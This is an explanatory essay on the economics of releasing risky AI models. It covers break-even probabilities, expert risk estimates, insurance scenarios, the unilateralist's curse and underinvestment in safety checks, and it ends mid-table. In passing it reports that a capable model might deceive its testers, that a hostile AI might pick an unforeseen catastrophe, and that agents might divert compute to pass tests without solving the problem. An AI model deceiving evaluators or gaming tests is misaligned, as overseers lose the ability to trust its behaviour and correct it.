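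In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, counts years of life instead of dollars, and only for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting isn't safe for people alive today either.

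He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, its medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live for about 1,400 more years. If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If the medicine gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

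A higher average is not necessarily a better outcome for the people concerned. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would count as an improvement if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would agree, and Bostrom doubts that many would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. Some of his later models allow for this reluctance, but they still mostly favour launching within a few years unless the risk is very high.

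Those models also include the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. In the simplest of them, 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. With a starting risk of 6%, waiting is worthwhile under Bostrom's formula only if safety work cuts the risk by nearly a third every year. For a short delay, however, 2.5% is far too high. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that death rate, the formula makes waiting worthwhile if safety work cuts the risk by about a tenth a year.

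Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is finished, because researchers can then test the system itself. His models that include this effect often favour a pause of a few months or years at that point, which the hypothetical developer has reached. He adds that his results do not by themselves support any policy, since a badly designed pause could, for example, move the work to less careful countries.

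Gw should include any lives that a release saves, just as H includes the deaths it causes. About 31 million people die in six months. If releasing the invented model now rather than in six months prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 310,000 people, worth $310 billion at $1 million each. Gw would rise to $560 billion, and at a 6% risk the release would be worth $226 billion to the world instead of −$65 billion. But a single release is unlikely to save so many people so soon. Bostrom doubts that even AI close to superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials.

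The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to support his view. Preferences would also differ between people. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable.

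### Whether to count future people

Human extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth, more than a million for each person alive today. Valuing each of those lives at $1 million would make H so large that the hypothetical release would break even at a risk of about 1 in 40 billion.

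People who count future generations argue that a life beginning in 2200 matters as much as one that began in 1990. Others reply that someone who is never born does not exist to be harmed. People also disagree about how to combine different people's welfare. Growiec and Prettner describe one view on which total welfare matters, so a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small, happy one. On another view, only average welfare matters, and the number of future people makes no difference.

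Counting even one later generation, the same size as today's population, nearly doubles the best level of spending on safety in Jones's spending model. Giving the distant future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, with gamma at 2 and AI bringing unlimited wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

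That second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If humanity could have the same long lives at lower risk by waiting ten years, someone who cared equally about every future generation would usually wait, since ten years is very little compared with the whole future. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Häggström sympathizes with counting future people but calls it an impractical detour, since AI threatens people who are already alive. He is right that it changes little for the hypothetical release. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 6% risk is far above the break-even probability whether or not future people are counted. Counting them would change the decision only for risks between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 40 billion, and nobody can measure the danger of a new model that precisely.

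### Risk without consent

All these sums add one person's gains to another's losses, and some people think this is the wrong way to decide. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. On the strictest version of this view, imposing such a risk on people without their permission is wrong even if the expected value to the world is positive.

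If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Valued at $1 million each, those deaths come to $8 billion, so the expected benefit to the world would still far exceed the expected harm. Häggström doesn't think the 8,000 expected deaths are enough on their own to rule out taking such a risk, since philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses. But he also doesn't think a company is entitled to take the risk just because the expected value is positive.

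Doctors need each patient's informed consent before operating. Häggström recognises that this rule would not work here, because a single refusal could stop any project that affects everyone. People also impose small risks on each other all the time, for instance by driving. He instead asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

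Voters would have to agree on the highest extinction risk they would accept for the benefits of AI, and people's answers differ widely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested calling this limit a person's "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because if every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

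A vote would not satisfy the strictest view, because whichever side lost would still face a risk it had refused. If a majority chose to wait, for example, some people with fatal diseases might die because a cure came later than it would have with an earlier release, and they would not have agreed to the delay.

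## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

The calculations for the company and for the world both depend on p, the amount by which a release raises the probability of catastrophe. Car insurers estimate the probability of a crash by counting past crashes. No AI release has caused a catastrophe yet, so developers have to rely on expert opinion, tests or imagined scenarios.

### One release and all of AI

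Most published estimates cover AI as a whole. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". That figure covers every company's models. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", so most of the risk in that estimate must come from models that nobody has released yet.

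Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10% and comes equally from 50 releases. Each release then adds about 0.21%, or 1 in 475. At that probability, a release has a positive expected payoff for the invented company, which breaks even at 9.1%, but a negative one for the world, which breaks even at 1 in 32,000 if the catastrophe is extinction. If five especially capable models account equally for all of the risk, each adds about 2.1% and the other 45 add nothing. A developer therefore can't work out p from the total alone. It also has to judge how dangerous its own model is compared with the others, and whether a rival would soon release something similar anyway.

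### How small risks add up

Häggström's warning about 35 releases at 2% each follows from a simple formula. If every release independently carries the same risk p, the chance of getting through n releases without a catastrophe is:

chance of no catastrophe = (1 − p)^n

At 2% per release, this chance is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35.

| Risk per release | Chance of no catastrophe after 35 releases | Releases until that chance falls below half |
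|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.6% | 693 |
| 1% | 70.3% | 69 |
| 2% | 49.3% | 35 |
| 6% | 11.5% | 12 |

To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. Any limit on risk therefore has to specify how many releases it covers.

The formula overstates the total risk if the releases share a single danger. Suppose all developers use the same training method, and there is a 2% chance that it has a flaw that will cause a catastrophe at the first release. Then 35 releases carry the same 2% risk as one, and surviving the first shows that the rest are safe. The risks of real releases are probably partly shared. A harmless model is some evidence that the next one will be harmless too, but weak evidence if the next one is much more capable.

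### What experts and developers estimate

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The mean was 16.2%, because some gave very high numbers, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

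Two other surveys used lower thresholds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. For one question, the panel considered both slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes how 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk.

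| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
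| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |
| 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale | Next five years | Over 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |

None of these people estimated the risk of the hypothetical catastrophe, whose $5 trillion in harm is equivalent to 500,000 deaths at $10 million each. That is 10,000 times the panel's threshold of 50 deaths, but less than a thousandth of the roughly 800 million deaths in its larger catastrophe. The 272 experts came closest, although their definition also covered losses of $100 billion, a fiftieth as much.

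The panel's comparison of slow and rapid progress is the closest of these to p, because p is also a difference between two possible futures. Rapid progress raises the median estimate by 8 percentage points, but that is the effect of a whole industry moving faster for years. One company's release would account for only a small part of it.

Definitions also differ among the best-known individual estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Amodei's 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk of extinction itself at 10–20%. At the extremes, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer,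 considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Semafor reports that he has also told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median of around 50% when asked nearly the same question as the AI researchers, whose median was 5%. The difference is probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event. AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by leaving risk out of its invitations and paying people to take part. According to its *FAQ*, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Still, only 15% of those invited replied, and Katja Grace, who led the survey, thinks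 people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

Experts and superforecasters (people with a history of accurate predictions) differ roughly tenfold in their estimates of existential risk, as Kauk notes, and their record so far gives no reason to prefer either group's figure. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to both groups. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of them, on subjects such as renewable energy and AI test scores (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). The two groups were about equally accurate on those questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

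Agreement among estimates can also mislead. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. But the models have probably learned the answer from published polls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent estimates would be.

### Testing the model itself

A developer can also test its own model before releasing it. Under OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which Häggström describes, testers rated a model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The highest of the four became the model's overall rating. Someone still has to judge what value of p a "high" rating implies, because the ratings are not probabilities. Häggström argues that good test results can't establish that a model is safe, because testers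 can try only a small fraction of the situations it will meet and a sufficiently capable model might deceive them.

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. The physicists had equations for nuclear reactions, but AI developers facing a similar problem have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

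A better estimate of p would be valuable even if it didn't make the model safer. Suppose the hypothetical model's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 11%. The average is 6%, so the expected payoffs are still $17 billion for the company and −$65 billion for the world. If an instant, perfectly reliable test could show which figure is right, the company would release the model at 1% but not at 11%. Since a release at 1% is worth $197.5 billion to the world and would happen half the time, the world's expected payoff would rise to about $99 billion.

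The test is therefore worth about $164 billion to the world. It raises the company's expected payoff only from $17 billion to $22.25 billion, so a self-interested company would pay no more than $5.25 billion for it.

### Written scenarios and insurers' estimates

A survey usually asks for one number that covers many different ways things could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose building an estimate from detailed stories instead. Their main worry is that analysts will overlook disasters unlike any in the past. The method has six steps:

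1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new overall figure.
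5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. The example gives the time of day and the number of train lines because these details help underwriters estimate the cost.

A scenario's expected loss is its probability multiplied by its cost. Suppose underwriters give one catastrophe a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $200 billion, and another a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $5 trillion. The expected losses are $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion a year, for a total of $0.7 billion. An estimate based only on past AI disasters would put both at zero, because neither catastrophe has happened yet.

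To find p for a single release, the underwriters would have to estimate each scenario's probability twice, once assuming the developer releases the model and once assuming it doesn't. The difference is the risk that the release adds through that scenario, and p is the sum of these differences. The scenarios must not overlap, or some disasters will be counted twice.

Underwriters estimate the probabilities of stories that other people write, so they can give a frightening but far-fetched story a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues think this division of roles would reduce panic as well as complacency. They acknowledge that it could fail if the underwriters were too anxious, since one inflated estimate might lead a regulator to block a model worth releasing.

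*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a yearly exercise for AI disasters, similar to one the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate its cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. One of the larger estimates, more than $240 billion, was for an attack on nuclear power plants. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run.

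In the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Copying the exercise directly for AI would therefore help to estimate H, the world's loss, but not p. The estimates of H would also be too low, because insurers estimate what they and the government would pay, and much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would be uninsured. Carpenter and colleagues also recognise that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, which would make them harder to estimate than a local attack.

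Nobody can check an estimate for a disaster that hasn't happened. *Dark Speculation* deals with this by assuming that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. But if they all make the same mistake, more rounds will only make them more confident in a wrong answer. The total also leaves out every catastrophe that nobody has imagined. These may matter most, since an AI system working against people might deliberately choose a catastrophe they had not prepared for. The paper therefore suggests keeping some of the stories secret.

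### Weitzman's fat tails

*Dark Speculation* also assumes that the average loss from a catastrophe is finite. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected losses might be infinite. His argument depends on "fat tails", which means that as losses get larger, their probability falls only slowly.

Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a probability of 1%. It adds $10 billion to the expected loss. If a disaster ten times as large is always 100 times less likely, the $10 trillion disaster adds $1 billion, the $100 trillion disaster adds $0.1 billion, and the total never exceeds about $11.1 billion. But if a disaster ten times as large is only ten times less likely, each one adds another $10 billion, and the total keeps growing as long as larger disasters are possible.

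Weitzman thought limited evidence could give a probability distribution fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely. Analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary as well as the average, and the less sure they are about the variation, the more weight they must give to extremes. He also assumed that losses hurt more as people get poorer, without any upper limit. Together these assumptions make the expected loss of welfare infinite, which would justify paying almost anything to prevent a catastrophe. Weitzman didn't recommend that, but concluded that the results of such calculations depend heavily on guesses about the extremes. William Nordhaus replied that the infinite result holds only under special assumptions about both the tail and people's aversion to losses.

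If only people alive today count, the loss from an AI catastrophe is limited to about $8 quadrillion, at $1 million a life. Even so, a small chance of extinction can determine whether a release is worthwhile. At a 3% risk of the $5 trillion catastrophe, the hypothetical release is worth $92.5 billion to the world. An additional 1 in 80,000 chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $100 billion, making the release harmful on balance. If the additional chance were 1 in 8 million, which no existing method can distinguish from 1 in 80,000, the expected cost would be only $1 billion.

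### When probabilities are tiny

Some philosophers doubt that expected value is a good guide when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, and he guesses that the probability is above 10⁻³⁰. Multiplying even that probability by Bostrom's largest estimates of how many people could live in the future if humanity settled other galaxies gives trillions of expected deaths, which, taken literally, would mean that no one should cross a street.

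One reply is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero, which ignores risks that add up. If a million independent decisions each carry a one-in-a-million risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 63%. Another reply is to limit how much any outcome can count, which means that a billion more deaths make no difference beyond the limit. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2024 that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of vast outcomes has a serious drawback. It either recommends giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, recommends refusing vast gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or ranks options inconsistently, so that A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C.

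The objection that a risk is too small to take seriously has little force against a 6% risk, which is much higher than the yearly chance of a house fire. A risk of 1 in 80,000 isn't too small either, since aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The objection is stronger against calculations that include vast numbers of future people, where a risk of 1 in 40 billion can decide the answer.

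### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who care only about the public good can release too many dangerous models. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgment, the action happens more often than it should.

Suppose five public-minded developers could each release a model like the invented one. The true risk is 6%, but they estimate it at 3%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 9%. Each releases its model only if its estimate is below the world's break-even probability of 4.76%, so four do not release. The developer with the 3% estimate calculates that a release is worth $92.5 billion to the world and releases its model. At the true risk, the release is worth −$65 billion. The five estimates average 6%, but a model is still released because the outcome depends on the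 lowest estimate, not the average.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with auctions, where the winner may be the bidder who most overestimates the item's value. Similarly, the developer that releases a dangerous AI system may be the one that most underestimates its risk. The chance of such a release grows with the number of developers able to make it. If each developer independently has a 20% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to release, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five developers and 89% with ten.

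As a remedy, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone. The five developers could, for example, share their estimates and all use the average, in which case nobody would release. Even without such an agreement, the optimistic developer could notice that four competent rivals were holding back and suspect that its estimate was too low. But averaging helps only if the developers make different mistakes, because if they all overlook the same danger, the average will also be too low.

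Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite error. If the true risk were 3% and five developers estimated it at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, the one with the 5% estimate would block a release worth $92.5 billion to the world. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. That may be true of most inventions and discoveries, but a developer can't undo a catastrophe the way it can later release a model it wrongly held back.

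Self-interest would do more harm than the curse in this example. If the same five developers counted only their own gains and losses, their break-even probability would be 9.1%, and all of them would release, even the one that estimated the risk at 9%.

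## Comparing the two calculations

At a 6% risk of catastrophe, releasing the hypothetical model is worth $17 billion to the company and −$65 billion to the world. The table shows how both results change with the risk.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected payoff for the company | Expected value to the world | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +$33.5 billion | +$92.5 billion | Release, for both |
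| 4.76% | +$23.8 billion | 0 | Release for the company, either for the world |
| 6% | +$17 billion | −$65 billion | Release for the company, wait for the world |
| 9.1% | 0 | −$227 billion | Either for the company, wait for the world |
| 12% | −$16 billion | −$380 billion | Wait, for both |

In expectation, releasing the model benefits the company but harms the world only when the risk is between 4.76% and 9.1%. Below that range the release benefits both, and above it the company holds the model back out of self-interest.

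A dispute about a release may therefore come from different estimates of the risk rather than from selfishness. Managers who sincerely estimate the risk at 3% would release the model even if they counted everyone's losses, like the optimistic developer in the unilateralist's curse example.

### The test of the two shares

A developer accepts too much risk when its own break-even probability is higher than the world's:

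Gf / (Gf + A) > Gw / (Gw + H)

Dividing the top and bottom of the left side by Gf, and of the right side by Gw, gives:

1 / (1 + A/Gf) > 1 / (1 + H/Gw)

This is true exactly when A/Gf is smaller than H/Gw. The hypothetical company could lose $10 for every dollar it might gain, while the world could lose $20 for every dollar, so the gamble is more attractive to the company. Rearranging gives a simple test:

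Gf / Gw > A / H

The left side is the share of the world's gains that the developer captures, and the right side is the share of the world's losses that it bears. A developer accepts too much risk exactly when the first share is larger than the second. Here the company captures 20% of the gains ($50 billion of $250 billion) and bears 10% of the losses ($500 billion of $5 trillion).

Faivre and Cen write that firms capture the private gains from frontier development but do not account for the harm from catastrophic risks in their release decisions. That alone does not show that they release too much. For example, a developer that bears only 10% of the losses is still too cautious if it captures only 5% of the gains.

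The next table applies the test to harder cases. In each, the company stands to gain $50 billion or lose $500 billion, so its break-even probability is 9.1%.

| Case | Share of gains captured | Share of losses borne | World's break-even probability | The company is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% | 10% | 4.76% | Too willing to release |
| Harm of $2.5 trillion | 20% | 20% | 9.1% | Right at every risk |
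| Harm of $1 trillion | 20% | 50% | 20% | Too cautious |
| Company captures 2.2% of the gains, harm of $5 trillion | 2.2% | 10% | 31% | Too cautious |
| Company captures 2.2% of the gains, harm of $50 trillion | 2.2% | 1% | 4.3% | Too willing to release |
| Human extinction | 20% | 0.006% | 0.003% | Too willing to release |

If the company captures only 2.2% of the gains, Nordhaus's estimate for innovators in general, it is too willing to release only when the harm exceeds about $23 trillion, because $500 billion is 2.2% of that amount. In the extinction case, the company's break-even probability is about 2,900 times the world's.

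Since catastrophes vary in size, H should be an average over all the catastrophes a release might cause, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a catastrophe has a 99% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm and a 1% chance of killing everyone, at a cost of $8 quadrillion. The average harm is then about $85 trillion and the company bears only 0.6% of it, so even a company that captured 2.2% of the gains would be too willing to release.

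### How much of the gain developers capture

Surveys of AI users give some evidence on the share of gains that developers capture. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a hypothetical payment, chosen at random for each person from between $1 and $500. From the March 2026 answers, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50, although half would accept about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a benefit to consumers of $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual benefit at $183 billion in July 2026.

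Consumers worldwide paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft an estimated $14.2 billion for their AI tools in 2025, which is less than 8% of the consumers' benefit and the companies' revenue combined. Collis made a similar comparison for the United States in 2024 and found that companies received about 7% of the gains and consumers received the rest.

If the company's share were 7%, its $50 billion gain would imply a gain to the world of about $714 billion. The release would be worth $371 billion to the world at a 6% risk, and the company would be too cautious. The conclusion that it releases too readily therefore depends on both the 20% share in the original figures and the size of the catastrophe.

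But the surveys measure the value of having AI tools at all, whereas a single release only improves on the tools people already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no systematic difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued their access to AI. If the tools are close substitutes, most of the company's $50 billion may come from its rivals. If those rivals lose $40 billion and customers gain $20 billion, the world gains only $30 billion, and the company's gain is 167% of the world's. For one release, this share could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to more than 100%.

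### When a developer is too cautious

If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the company still refuses any risk above 9.1%, although release benefits the world on average at any risk below 20%. At a 15% risk, the company would lose $32.5 billion on average and the world would gain $62.5 billion, though a cautious person might still refuse a 15% chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

A company is most likely to be this cautious when courts can make it pay for all the harm it does. If a disaster costs $500 billion, the company bears the whole loss but still captures only 20% of the gains. It stops when the probability of disaster reaches 9.1%, while the world breaks even at 33%.

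Legal scholars have reached the same point. Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) argues that whether to make people pay for all the harm they cause, or only for harm they cause carelessly, depends partly on how much of the benefit from their activity goes to others. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this to AI with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students learns to hack into a crypto wallet and steals the money. Requiring the developer to pay for every such theft seems wrong to Ramakrishnan. It would also discourage useful models, because the developer would pay for the thefts but receive little of the value that honest students produce.

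Governments have sometimes limited liability for new technologies. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists Covid vaccines, SpaceX rocket launches and mobile phone towers as examples. The case for a limit is strong for vaccines, because vaccinated people are less likely to infect others, who pay the manufacturer nothing. A manufacturer that had to pay for every side effect might therefore make too little vaccine. The case is much weaker for a $5 trillion catastrophe, because the company would avoid 90% of that loss even without a government limit.

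The same developer can therefore be too cautious about harms it could pay for and too careless about larger ones. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies face too much or too little liability may come from people imagining accidents of different sizes.

### Whether unpaid benefits cancel unpaid harms

Some economists object that concern about AI's externalities is one-sided. The blog post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* makes this argument about compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Chip makers learn by producing, which makes later chips cheaper for people who didn't pay for that experience. If such benefits exceed the uncompensated harms, compute should be subsidized rather than taxed.

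In the hypothetical case, at a 6% risk, the expected unpaid benefit to the rest of the world is 0.94 × $200 billion = $188 billion, and the expected unpaid harm is 0.06 × $4.5 trillion = $270 billion. The benefit offsets about two thirds of the harm. At a 3% risk, the benefit is $194 billion, which exceeds the harm of $135 billion. The two are equal at a risk of about 4.3%, so at that level the release is worth the same to the company as to the world.

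For the company to make the right decision at every level of risk, its share of the gains must equal its share of the losses. If the harm is $2.5 trillion, both shares are 20%, so the company's expected payoff is one-fifth of the world's and always has the same sign. The objection is right in that case. If the harm is smaller, the company's share of the losses is larger than its share of the gains, so it can be too cautious.

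The argument that the company's unpaid benefits to the world offset the harm fails when the harm is large enough. If everyone died, the company would bear 1/16,000 of the loss. For the unpaid benefits to make up for this, the world would have to gain more than $800 trillion, which is 16,000 times the company's $50 billion. That gain is over six times what the world produces in a year, and it would have to come from releasing one model now instead of later.

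The people who receive the unpaid benefits are also not always the ones at risk. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. Customers' gains belong in the test because the company doesn't receive them and so has no reason to count them. But even if the total is positive, customers' gains do not compensate a farmer who never uses AI for the risk of being killed by it.

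### What safety is worth to each side

Lowering the risk makes the loss less likely and the gain more likely. Each percentage point is therefore worth 1% of the gain and the loss added together:

value to the company = 1% × (Gf + A) = 1% × $550 billion = $5.5 billion

value to the world = 1% × (Gw + H) = 1% × $5.25 trillion = $52.5 billion

Cutting the risk from 6% to 5% is worth almost ten times as much to the world as to the company. If the company is going to release the model anyway, it will pay $5 billion for a safety measure that removes one percentage point of risk, but not $6 billion or $50 billion, although the world would gain at all three prices.

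Suppose $20 billion of extra testing and repairs would cut the risk from 6% to 3%. The company's expected payoff would rise from $17 billion to $33.5 billion, but only $13.5 billion would remain after paying for the work, so the company would not do it. For the world, the same $20 billion would turn an expected loss of $65 billion into an expected gain of $72.5 billion. If the company could not release at 6%, it would do the work, because its expected payoff would be $13.5 billion instead of zero.

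The gap is far wider if the catastrophe is extinction. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per American, removing one percentage point of risk is worth about $34 trillion to the United States alone, while the company's $5.5 billion comes to about $16 per American.

Safety work also uses computing power that a developer could sell or use for something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, researching safety and serving customers. Shifting computing power to safety from customers reduces their service without delaying more capable models, while shifting it from capability research delays those models and gives safety researchers more time. In the main version of the model, doing the safety work early with computing power taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe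 from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the initial danger is greater. These reductions apply to a whole period of rapid progress and depend on assumptions about how well safety research works. If they are roughly right, a developer could greatly reduce the risk by giving up sales, but a self-interested one would weigh those lost sales against only its own small share of the benefit.

### A model of too little checking

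Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the same problem in companies that put AI agents to work. AI keeps getting cheaper, but checking its work takes human time and experience, so companies are tempted to use output that nobody has checked. The model measures the resulting damage as:

unchecked harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × amount of AI work

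If AI does 1,000 units of work, 90% of it serves what people want and people check 60% of it, then 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units of harmful output get through. Raising the share checked to 80% would halve that to 20.

Each company pays the full cost of its own checking but bears only a fraction, written ϑ (theta), of the cost of failures. It keeps adding checks until:

cost of a little more checking = ϑ × harm which that checking prevents

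The best result for society comes when ϑ is 1. At any lower value companies check too little, and their effort falls to zero as ϑ does. If the cost of each further check rises in proportion to the checking already done, and each check prevents the same amount of harm, a company that bears a tenth of the cost of failures does a tenth of the checking it should. The corresponding fraction in the hypothetical case is $5.5 billion divided by $52.5 billion, or 10.5%.

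Catalini and colleagues give a second reason why companies check AI too little. When one company works out how to check AI, others can copy its tools and learn from its experience, so part of the benefit goes to firms that paid nothing. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since the two may share blind spots. A company could then report that it checks almost everything while the true risk rises.

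The model explains why safety spending falls short, but we can't use it to calculate the shortfall because nobody has measured ϑ for a real AI company. Its rule for checking also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, so the model is better evidence that companies spend too little on safety than that they use AI too much.

More checking by every firm may also achieve less than the same effort by one firm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes AI agents that divert some of a firm's computing power from useful work, for example to passing tests without solving the intended problem. This raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. When all firms check more, the AI does more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less profit, which gives the agents more reason to divert power again. Pinter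 finds that moving some money from AI capacity into checking can still make people better off.

He also finds that markets can invest too little in AI as well as too much. In a one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises welfare. But in an example with two industries, software and devices, more AI in the device industry makes software scarcer and raises its price. The software industry's AI agents then do more useful work, and total diverted power falls. Because more AI lowers the common risk in this case, firms acting alone build too little of it.

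### Using less AI and still too much

In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) shows that a company can cut back because of risk and still not be careful enough. In his model, a firm chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it from hackers. Wider use makes the firm more productive but gives hackers more ways in and more to damage. Some of the damage falls on outsiders, such as customers whose data the hackers steal.

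The table gives an index of how widely a firm uses AI in each of four industries. The last column shows the best level for society if a regulator can limit AI use but the firm chooses its own security spending.

| Industry | If there were no risk | What the firm chooses | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.00 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
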